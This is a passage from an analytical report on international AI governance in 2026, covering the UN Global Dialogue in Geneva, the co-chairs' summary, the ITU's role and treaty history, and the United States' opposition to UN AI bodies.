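The co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, their countries' UN ambassadors. They consulted governments and other groups for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The co-chairs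 also asked how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing initiatives. Aneja and Gupta, who work at the research group Digital Futures Lab, credit the co-chairs with not taking the Dialogue's value for granted.

The United Nations grouped the resolution's seven topics into four themes: the implications of AI; gaps in capacity; safety and the compatibility of national rules; and human rights and human oversight.

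A government minister and someone from outside government jointly chaired a separate discussion on each theme. Gabon's digital economy minister and the co-founder of Yellow.ai, an AI company, chaired the first. According to the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, the discussions were supposed to produce practical ideas for the co-chairs' summary.

López had told reporters in April that the process should lead to tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In January, Camelli and de Mooij had warned in their paper for the NYU Center on International Cooperation against "two days of scripted national statements". Such statements took up much of the programme, though not all of it. Governments had about three and a half hours in the plenary. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on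 AI Governance* gave them two hours on the first day, and they had another one and a half on the second. Ministers had three minutes each. Heads of government and speakers for groups of states had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. Uruguay's delegate, who spoke for the Group of 77 and China, ran out of time mid-sentence.

The themed discussions were not much freer. Jovan Kurbalija of the Diplo Foundation, who co-chaired the one on capacity, counted 43 speakers in three hours, or about four minutes each.

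### Who came and who spoke

Published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page also gives 163 countries. But *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

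The higher number may include people who registered but never came. Amandeep Gill of the UN's digital office told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The lower figures appeared after the event and are probably safer to use. If 163 countries sent delegations, at least 30 UN members did not, although Guterres spoke in his speech of 193 nations stepping through the door together.

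Fewer still addressed the plenary. The transcripts of the two government sessions record 56 speakers, including those who spoke for groups. On the second day the co-chairs apologised to delegations that had not had a turn and invited them to email their statements. Twenty of the 56 speakers came from Africa, where most states had belonged to none of the AI initiatives that the Advisory Body counted.

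Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub, an African legal technology group, reported to the plenary on the human rights discussion and named two people who had missed the meeting because they were refused visas. She also said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 on the journey and some others only €200, but she gave no source for the figures. Her remarks are in *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' transcript of the second day.

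### What "capacity first" means for an agreement

Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group in the consultations to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, institutions, data and computing power to use and govern AI.

The submissions were not a vote, and a government that ranks capacity first may still want strong safety rules. Most UN members are developing countries, so any ranking by governments is likely to lean towards their priorities. But the same governments would negotiate any treaty, so a company or campaign group that puts safety first has to persuade them. Many governments rank safety second or third, so a universal agreement would probably have to be a bargain in which poorer countries accept safety rules and richer ones help pay for training and computing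 power.

The Group of 77's statement, in the United Nations transcript, suggests what its members would ask for. The group called for capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, new forms of voluntary financing, a Dialogue that leads to practical work, and better coordination inside the UN. None of these requests would put a duty on AI developers, and the financing would be voluntary, so states could meet them without a treaty. This weakens the case for a grand bargain, because developing countries would be making a binding concession in return for money that donors could withdraw.

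Some of them want firmer promises. Pakistan's technology minister told the second day's plenary that "inclusion without investment is an empty promise" and supported the proposed Global Fund for AI, as did Zimbabwe. Guterres said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund. Private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and he called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries a rounding error by comparison.

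Capacity also affects whether a country can keep its promises. Indonesia's minister summed up her government's position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said his country faces an impossible choice between taking unacceptable risks and falling behind, because it has to meet the same standards as richer countries without their scale. Negotiators could give poorer countries longer deadlines, or have some duties begin only once help has arrived.

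This argument has less force for frontier AI. Malawi has no frontier developer to inspect, so a duty on governments to have such models tested would be a very small burden. It would still need expertise, because otherwise it would have to take other countries' test results on trust. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, similarly argued on the closing panel that countries with no say over AI face the same risks as everyone else, so closing the divide and governing the risks are a single agenda.

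### Where states agreed

Many speakers raised access to AI. A post on EJIL: Talk! describes access, along with the ability to govern the technology, as the one recurring theme that fits the UN's mandate and could lead to actual commitments. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean have more than 660 million people but attract 1% of global investment in AI, and Uganda's put Africa's share of the world's AI computing power at under 1%. More than 20 states have nominated training centres for a new UN-supported network, and Senegal spoke on the network's behalf. China promoted its open-source models, and even the American delegate, who wanted AI security to rest on voluntary cooperation with industry, offered to spread American technology abroad.

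Agreement on access gets harder once the term means something specific. Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, a group of states that China says it will use to support other countries. The group urged governments not to take unilateral economic measures that break international law. A country that restricts exports of advanced chips could hardly accept such a clause if others meant it to cover those restrictions.

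Aneja and Gupta think the UN treats limited access to AI as a deficit to overcome, and so avoids asking who profits when a risky technology spreads and whether it works in development projects at all. They have a point, but several speakers in Geneva talked about more than access. Joëlle Barral of the Scientific Panel described an AI system that helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness only because an existing health network could treat the patients it found. The Group of 77 asked for stronger universities, regulators and research centres, which would help countries turn down AI systems that don't work.

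Child protection had broad support as well. Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies:

- test a system for risks to children, under independent oversight, before children can use it;
- never let AI generate sexual images of children, and detect, report and remove any that appear;
- connect a child in distress to real human support.

France described a G7 initiative on children's rights that Estonia, Brazil, Morocco and the European Union had backed. Indonesia reported that platforms had closed five million accounts under a new rule that bars children under 16 from high-risk services. Austria has set its minimum age for social media at 14. Governments that disagree about AI in general can agree on children partly because many already have laws to protect them.

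UNESCO took the most concrete step towards a new instrument. Its director-general, Khaled El-Enany, announced that the agency was starting to consider a "new global normative instrument" to protect children and young people in the age of AI. He did not say whether it would be binding. If UNESCO's member states went ahead, they could write the text at UNESCO without giving the Global Dialogue any power to negotiate.

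States also came closer to agreement on safety than the ranking of priorities suggests. The Group of Friends wanted countries to share risk-assessment tools and safety-test data. Cambodia proposed cooperating to monitor incidents, and the chairs of the discussion on safe AI recommended shared evaluation methods and incident reporting. Governments could start with a non-binding arrangement of this kind, since sharing a test does not oblige anyone to stop selling a model that fails it.

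### Human rights and security

The legal scholars found that the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their statements, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based AI governance on international human rights law. The scholars conclude that jurisdictions are divided over the need for a global approach based on human rights.

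That conclusion is a little too strong. Uruguay mentioned human rights in its own speech, though not in the statement it delivered for the Group of 77. India, Indonesia, Botswana, Eswatini and Mozambique, all developing countries, also mentioned them in their own speeches. Japan did not, but an omission from a three-minute statement is weak evidence that it objects. The omission from the bloc's statement suggests that the Group of 77 and China have no common position on human rights to bring to a negotiation. Since the bloc often negotiates as one, it could resist a draft based on human rights even if many of its members had no objection.

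Some states would insist on such a draft. Switzerland spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, and warned about arbitrary surveillance and the weakening of democratic institutions. Spain's minister spoke of defending human rights against "techno-fascism".

The main difficulty with peace and security is where to discuss them. The mandate covers only civilian AI, but speakers kept bringing up weapons. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Iraq's minister wanted AI kept away from warfare, and Iceland's president opposed letting machines decide to take a human life. The legal scholars noted that the statements contained very little about which forum should prevent AI from becoming a danger to peace. Aneja and Gupta add that the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance was largely missing from the Dialogue.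 The omission of civilian surveillance is harder to excuse because it was within the mandate.

### Who asked for binding rules

At least seven states used the plenary to ask for stronger international rules or an agreement, though they meant different things:

| State | Speaker | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | State secretary in the chancellery | A "binding framework", because voluntary guidelines are not enough |
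| Eswatini | Prime minister | Legal frameworks that are enforceable nationally and across borders, with audits and remedies |
| Luxembourg | Prime minister | Binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short |
| Georgia | President | A "robust international legal architecture" to balance concentrated power |
| Mali | Communication minister | An international framework with clear rules that respect developing countries' rights |
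| Algeria | Telecommunications minister | A just and responsible global agreement |
| Bahrain | Telecommunications minister | Exploratory work for a study on a global AI treaty |

Austria and Eswatini made the clearest requests. Luxembourg's request was conditional, and its prime minister's example was military AI, which the Dialogue cannot cover. A non-binding text could satisfy both Mali's and Algeria's requests. Bahrain was the only one of the seven countries to propose work on an AI treaty by name, but the work it described, with the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, was preparation for a study.

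None of them named a forum, a deadline or a resolution that would start negotiations, and none is home to a leading frontier developer. Austria and Luxembourg belong to the European Union, but the EU's joint statement did not ask for a treaty. It offered to share Europe's experience with its own AI law and asked for a shared commitment to the principle that technology should benefit everyone.

Many other governments preferred interoperability, which means making different national rules work together. According to the UN transcript, the Dutch minister said this "does not mean one rulebook for the world". Indonesia and Kenya also distinguished it from uniformity, though Kenya wanted a common baseline for safety. The United Kingdom saw the UN's role as building shared evidence, maintaining principles and helping countries get support, and did not include drafting new rules. Interoperability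 is popular because a government can support it without giving up its own laws. However, it does little for a country that has no AI rules to connect, and it cannot settle how safe a frontier model has to be.

Most of the demands for red lines came from outside governments. According to IISD, Guterres made them one of his four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. He wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in justice, health care and policing. The Association for Progressive Communications, an international network of civil society groups, told delegates not to be afraid of red lines, especially on privacy and personal data. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for a "global AI governance floor" that makes clear what is unacceptable.

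These lines mostly concern how people use AI. The Advisory Body had suggested a different line, a ban on developing systems that nobody can control. Tallinn came closest when he asked for international pressure on developers to advance at a safe pace. Guterres also proposed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks. Few ministers took that up, although they had heard the Panel's warnings about losing control of AI on the first morning.

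### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs published their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they observed four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Lasting gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
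3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children from harm, need consideration throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

The summary has no legal force. It is the co-chairs' account of what they heard, and states neither negotiated nor adopted it, so a government can reject any sentence as the view of two ambassadors. The co-chairs also did not need anyone's consent for the wording, so they could list human rights as an area of convergence even though the Group of 77's statement had left them out. Negotiating that sentence might have taken weeks. In practice, the summary is useful as a starting point for later consultations, where a delegate can ask others whether they still agree with it.

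The choice of topics follows the governments' priorities. Capacity appears in two of the four areas. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes in Geneva and the first priority of most non-governmental groups, but it has no area of its own. The other half of that theme, the compatibility of national rules, appears in the fourth area. Apart from a general reference to risks and the point about children, the four areas contain nothing on how to make AI systems safe. They don't mention frontier models, testing or incident reports, although the chairs of the safety discussion had recommended to the plenary both shared evaluation and incident reporting.

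The co-chairs' list of shared views also omits binding rules and red lines. Only seven of 163 states asked for binding rules, so the co-chairs had reason to leave those requests out. But someone who read only the four areas would not learn that a prime minister had asked for enforceable rules or that Bahrain was exploring a study on a treaty.

The co-chairs also left the environment out of the first area, where they repeated the resolution's original list of AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications. In the first themed discussion, an official from the UN's environment agency had pointed out that the theme's title omitted the environment, and hoped to see it on the next agenda. Guterres had asked AI companies to publish their use of carbon, water and land.

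### A real voice, but no procedure

Even specialists had mixed opinions of the meeting. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion on 23 July at which several participants were optimistic. More than one called the Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of global AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and high-level and saw no clear path forward, given geopolitical tensions and the coming change of leadership at the UN.

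There is a fairly good case that the Dialogue gave developing countries a real voice. Ministers from countries that earlier AI initiatives had left out addressed the same plenary as the American, Chinese and European delegations. They also affected the result, since their main concern, capacity, dominates the summary. But influencing a summary is worth less than voting on a text, and much of what developing countries achieved was recognition of a problem they had described for years.

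People outside government had more reason to be disappointed. At a side meeting in Geneva that the Global Network Initiative helped to organise, participants agreed that international AI governance had created places to talk, but they found too little transparency about how their contributions affected the outcome. The 1,500 submissions are an example, because the consultations recorded that most groups outside government put safety first, yet the four areas give safety almost no space.

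Some of the proposals were quite specific, so the charge of abstraction is only half right. Chile wanted an international network of sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can try out AI systems under common rules. Thailand offered to host such tests. Lesotho proposed a framework to help governments organise scattered public data for use in AI, and Zimbabwe wanted countries to recognise each other's ethical standards for AI. But the Dialogue had no way to deal with these ideas. Speakers had three minutes each and there were no negotiations, so nobody had to respond to Chile's proposal, estimate the cost of its network or ask which other states would join.

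Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN has no authority to turn such talk into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and campaigners documented many of the harms long ago. They want the Dialogue to separate problems that need more discussion from those with enough evidence to justify mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. The co-chairs could sort the problems this way under the present mandate by reorganising the themes, but enforcement would need a decision by states. The chairs of the discussion on safe AI suggested a smaller change, which was to match the Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four themes and continue the work between the yearly meetings.

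Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, expected that by the next meeting, in May 2027, there would be progress on what governance has to cover, but not a "fully fledged agreement". Tallinn, on the same panel, objected that AI already changes every quarter and that governments meeting about it only once a year will have a problem.

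## The International Telecommunication Union's work on AI

The Global Dialogue took place in Geneva the same week as the AI for Good summit, which the ITU has run since 2017. The ITU is much older than the UN's AI bodies and, unlike them, can hold treaty conferences. That power covers only telecommunications, so the ITU's usefulness for an AI agreement depends on how far its member states are willing to extend its remit.

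### States, companies and treaties

Twenty European states founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It now has 194 member states, one more than the UN, and over 1,000 other members, mainly companies, universities and industry associations. Companies pay a fee and send engineers to write technical standards alongside government experts, but only states can vote at treaty conferences.

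The ITU administers two treaties besides its constitution and convention. The International Telecommunication Regulations cover services and networks that cross borders. The Radio Regulations set out which services may use which radio frequencies, and states revise them every three or four years. A government that wants protection for a satellite's frequencies sends the ITU a notice in a fixed format. ITU staff check the notice against the treaty, publish it so that other governments can object, and enter it in a register.

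An AI treaty with a register of large models could copy much of this procedure, but it would lack the incentive to register. Governments use the radio register because a country that ignores it risks interference with its own signals, whereas a developer loses nothing if its model is missing from a list.

The ITU's highest body is the Plenipotentiary Conference, where all member states meet every four years. It can amend the ITU's constitution if two thirds of the delegations with voting rights agree. To negotiate a general AI treaty at the ITU, states would probably have to amend the constitution first or argue that AI is a telecommunications matter.

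### Summits and the Ten Pillars

The ITU organises the AI for Good summit with help from more than 50 UN partner bodies and the Swiss government. Topics on the 2026 programme included deepfakes, energy demand and the security of AI agents. ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026) reports over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, but this figure also covers a separate forum on digital development held the same week.

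In 2024 the ITU added a day on governance, which by 2025 it called the AI Governance Dialogue. This is separate from the UN's Global Dialogue, which states had not yet created. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told the 2025 opening that over 9,000 people had come, up from 1,500 the year before, and that 76% were from developing countries. He called it the most inclusive platform for AI governance. The co-chairs' statement puts attendance at more than ten thousand. Both numbers probably count everyone at the exhibition centre, while the working discussion was a lunch for 220 experts and policymakers.

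The co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. They summarized the day in ten points, which the ITU calls the Ten Pillars for AI Governance. Most would fit in almost any UN text on AI: practical measures instead of declarations, a role for everyone affected, transparency, inclusion, help for poorer countries, care for the environment, and cooperation in fields such as health and farming.

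The rest come closer to what a treaty on frontier AI would need. In *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) called technical standards, benchmarks and audit protocols "foundational" for safe AI and wanted national policies to work together. They also wrote that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as models grow more capable. But even here the wording is loose, because they ask for wider access to computing power and for risk assessments of large models in one sentence, without suggesting who would assess what.

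No state negotiated or adopted the Pillars. The ITU reprinted them in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) and suggested that they "could provide a valuable input" to the Global Dialogue. A year later, the Dialogue's co-chairs echoed the Pillars on inclusion and capacity but not on testing or large models. The ITU's text therefore went further on frontier AI than the co-chairs' did, perhaps because it had less official standing and governments had less reason to worry about it.

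### Presidents and chief executives

On 2 July 2026 the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce. It has roughly 44 members, according to Tanner and colleagues. The members include heads of state or government from Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, and heads of UN agencies. Members from industry include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body.

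The executives on the Commission give the ITU access that the Scientific Panel does not have, because they can make promises for their companies. Panel members from industry sit as individual scientists. If the ITU wanted developers to share safety-test results in a common format, it could ask several of the most important ones directly.

So far the Commission has used this access to pursue other goals, giving priority at its first meeting on 8 July to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. It also called for urgent action on trust, equal access and practical uses of AI, according to IISD. Connecting more people is a good cause, but Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft can support it at no cost to themselves, since people who come online may become their customers. A request that costs the companies something would be a harder test.

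The new Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. The Broadband Commission has set targets and published reports on internet access, but it has not produced a treaty. The new Commission cannot bind anyone either. The leaders Tanner and colleagues name do not include the president of the United States or the president of China.

### What a technical standard can do for a treaty

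ITU standards, formally called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law, but several are used almost everywhere. One sets the format of the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Another, written with two partner organisations, is used to compress much of the world's online video.

Standards of this kind could give a treaty's duties a precise meaning. Suppose states agree to test frontier models for the ability to break into computer systems, and one model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each task. One country lets the model try each task once and reports a success rate of 10%. Another allows ten tries and counts a task as passed if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the second country will report a rate of about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though both tested the same model honestly. A standard could specify the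 tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the scoring method.

Standards could also supply some of the definitions that the Advisory Body and the Scientific Panel found missing. If a treaty requires human oversight, an inspector needs to know what to look for, such as whether a named person can stop the system and how long that takes.

Reporting formats are perhaps more useful in the short run. The Panel's September brief gave governments reason to pool incident reports, but to do so they would each have to record the same things, such as the type of system, what it did, who noticed and how people stopped it. States could adopt such a format without a treaty, and a later treaty could make it compulsory.

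The ITU has begun the first of these tasks. Its Study Group 21, a committee for multimedia standards, also works on benchmarks for AI models, and a workshop at the 2026 summit built on that work. At the same summit, according to Tanner and colleagues, a Chinese research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. But much of the experience with frontier models is elsewhere. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has evaluation agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. A benchmark written without these groups may be technically sound but still miss the abilities that worry governments most.

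Even a very good standard leaves the political decisions open. It can specify how to measure a model's success at hacking, but governments have to decide what success rate is too high, which developers must run the test and what happens to a model that fails. It also gives states no way to check each other's honesty.

The ITU's best-known successes are also a poor guide to how a safety standard would spread. Companies adopt the common video format because otherwise nobody could play their videos, but a company that skips an expensive safety test may release its model sooner. Governments therefore have to make a safety standard compulsory, through national law or a treaty that requires such laws.

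### The split in Dubai

In December 2012 the ITU hosted a conference in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. The regulations dated from 1988, when international traffic was mostly telephone calls and few people had heard of the internet.

The most ambitious proposal came from Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and a few others. It would have given states equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, which non-governmental organisations coordinate. Its sponsors withdrew it during the talks. Before the conference, European telephone companies had separately proposed that services sending large amounts of data should pay the networks that deliver it, but that proposal also failed.

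The final text was much milder. It had one article on network security and another on unsolicited bulk messages, and an attached non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU and governments to play a part in internet policy. Opponents feared that governments would cite the two articles to justify censorship, and saw the resolution as a way to bring the internet into the ITU. The ITU's leaders had promised to proceed by consensus, but on the second-last evening Iran called for a vote on a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications services. The line passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The United States, Britain and Canada then announced that they would not sign.

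Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai and 55 did not:

| | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in Dubai | 89 | 62% | Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore |
| Did not sign in Dubai | 55 | 38% | United States, all EU members, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya, Chile |

The revised treaty came into force in 2015 for the states that had accepted it, and the 1988 version still applies to the others.

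*Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, from CEPA, an American think tank that opposes a wider ITU remit, describes a victory over "authoritarians" in which more than 50 countries voted against changes that would have given the ITU control of the internet. The 55 countries withheld their signatures rather than voting against the text, some of them because they wanted to consult their governments first, and the text gave the ITU no control over the internet. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea signed it, so the split was not simply between democracies and dictatorships.

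The episode is more worrying for an AI treaty because the text was so mild. States split over two short articles and a non-binding resolution because they disagreed about whether the ITU should deal with the internet at all. Those that refused to sign had an alternative, since other organisations already ran the internet to their satisfaction. The majority won the vote on the preamble, but the country with the largest internet companies refused to sign. An AI treaty passed the same way would fail to cover many of the developers that most needed to be included.

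However, Dubai is weak evidence that the ITU is a bad host. The ITU regularly gets binding agreement on radio frequencies, even among states with very poor relations. It has no rival institution in that field, and every country suffers if the rules collapse. A shared danger from AI, such as an agent that escapes across borders, might create some of the same common interest. But competition between developers and the number of rival AI forums make AI look more like the internet than like radio.

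After Dubai, states moved cautiously. At the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference, in 2014, they limited its role in internet governance, and the American ambassador said he was happy with the results (Ermert, 2014, *ITU Plenipotentiary Outcome Limiting UN Agency Role In Internet Governance Deemed “Success”*).

### From Bucharest to Doha

The ITU's AI activities are based on a resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest that year. The United States was one of its sponsors. States produced the final text by merging drafts that included Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) and a European one. USCIB, an American business association, counted the AI resolution among those of most interest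 to its members and was pleased with many of the conference's results.

Two years later the American position was narrower. In *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), Australia, Canada and the United States proposed that the ITU write AI standards "in support of telecommunications". That would cover an AI system that manages a mobile network, but probably not a test of whether a chatbot can help design a weapon.

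For the 2026 conference in Doha, the United States went much further, proposing to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution, delete references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics. The new term followed an order to American diplomats, which ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026) reported in September. The prohibition mattered more because, read literally, it could have ended the ITU's governance reports and its support for the Global Dialogue.

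This account of the proposal comes from a critic, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He lists five other proposals on the same resolution and calls all of them modest. Three came from African, European and Arab groups, one from Australia, and one from China, India and Viet Nam jointly. China had signed the Dubai treaty and India had stayed out of it, so their joint proposal meant the old camps had at least partly changed.

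The conference ran from 9 to 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that representatives of 179 member states took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions. The other 21 did not necessarily withhold their signatures in protest. *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026) reports that states also re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who is American, with 164 of the 173 votes cast. Her support evidently included governments that disagree with one another about the ITU's remit.

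*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the states reached consensus on priorities that include AI. The ITU's announced priorities are AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical skills in developing countries. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the last day but restricted them to authorised users, so the public could not see what had happened to the American amendments. The United States wanted to stop work on governance, regulation and ethics. The announced priorities do not show whether it succeeded, because a programme limited to standards and training would be consistent with either outcome.

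States also argued again about the telecommunication regulations. Since Dubai, an expert group had completed a review of the treaty. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, a group of African countries proposed changes to the review process two days before the conference opened. Some proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations, while others would have ended the reviews. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed new negotiations and pointed to the divisions of 2012. CircleID notes that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how states resolved the dispute.

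### Whether AI talks belong at the ITU

The ITU has practical advantages as a host. Nearly every state is already a member, companies are used to working within it, and its staff know how to run technical negotiations in which diplomats and engineers have to understand each other. Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue has a comparable permanent organisation.

The ITU's weaknesses come partly from the same history. Many of the officials governments send to it work for telecommunications ministries and regulators and know about spectrum and cables. A treaty on frontier AI would also need people from security services, justice ministries and AI safety institutes. Critics see the ITU's work on AI as the latest step in a long expansion. Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, has observed that the ITU branched out into AI, electronic payments, cybersecurity and privacy while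 it was formally responsible only for telecommunications.

The ITU has a financial reason to keep expanding. Bogdan-Martin's 2026 report to the ITU's council, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, covers projects, training, standards and policy, and notes a request for additional funds. The ITU had made a similar request the year before, citing rapid growth and increasing demand from members. Such requests add to the rivalry between UN agencies that Oweke described, though they don't show that the work is unnecessary. Giving the treaty talks to the ITU would make UNESCO and the UN's digital office less willing to help.

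A more promising arrangement would be for states to negotiate an AI agreement elsewhere and ask the ITU and its partner standards organisations to maintain the test methods and incident formats in a technical annex. This would use the ITU's engineers and company members without asking hostile governments to accept it as an AI regulator. But if states accepted the American prohibition in Doha, even this role could be in doubt, because writing a test method for an AI treaty would plainly be work in support of AI governance. The next Plenipotentiary Conference after Doha is not due until 2030.

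## The February 2026 vote and the American and Chinese positions

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The United Nations' account of the meeting does not explain why those 72 members did not vote. Some may have been absent, and a few may have lost their vote under the Charter for falling two years behind on their contributions. The Group of 77 supported the Panel and has 134 members, more than the total number of yes votes, so a good number of developing countries did not vote for it. Governments that opposed the Panel could have voted no or abstained, so the low turnout is only weak evidence of hostility.

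### The reasons delegates gave

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, spoke of sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to Newsday, she also complained that the experts were not chosen transparently, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

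Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, argued that AI makes countries interdependent in ways that require frameworks "no State can build by itself". Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel, so the United States was at odds with many of its allies as well as with China and Russia.

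Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian expert on the list. The UN's account records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

At the same meeting, and without a vote, the Assembly appointed an American to the Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that oversees the UN system. The United States was contesting the UN's role in AI while keeping its own place in the organisation.

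### How the American position hardened

Six months earlier, the United States had let Resolution 79/325 pass without a vote. Then, on 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* says that Washington wanted each country to keep control of its own AI policy and preferred to work with like-minded countries. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the UN launched the Dialogue the day after Kratsios spoke.

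The same administration was in office in August and September, so a change of government does not explain the shift. Perhaps officials thought the August text too weak to be worth opposing and began to object once the UN started setting up the institutions. The drafters had made large concessions to reach consensus, but American support lasted less than six months.

Eight days after the February vote, Kratsios repeated the rejection at an AI summit in New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI cannot lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

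Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was a little more open in June. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some issues, and American officials were still talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats. But the administration remained opposed to developing any framework through international governing bodies.

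More than 60 ministers attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States was not boycotting the Dialogue, but other delegations could tell from her rank not to expect an American commitment.

Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, when France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly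 to the Security Council*, 2026). He took this position as AI was drawing more attention at the UN. That month, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

### Is the American objection sound?

Taken literally, the sovereignty argument does not apply to the UN's AI bodies. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, the Dialogue is not allowed to negotiate them, and a treaty would bind the United States only if the country ratified it.

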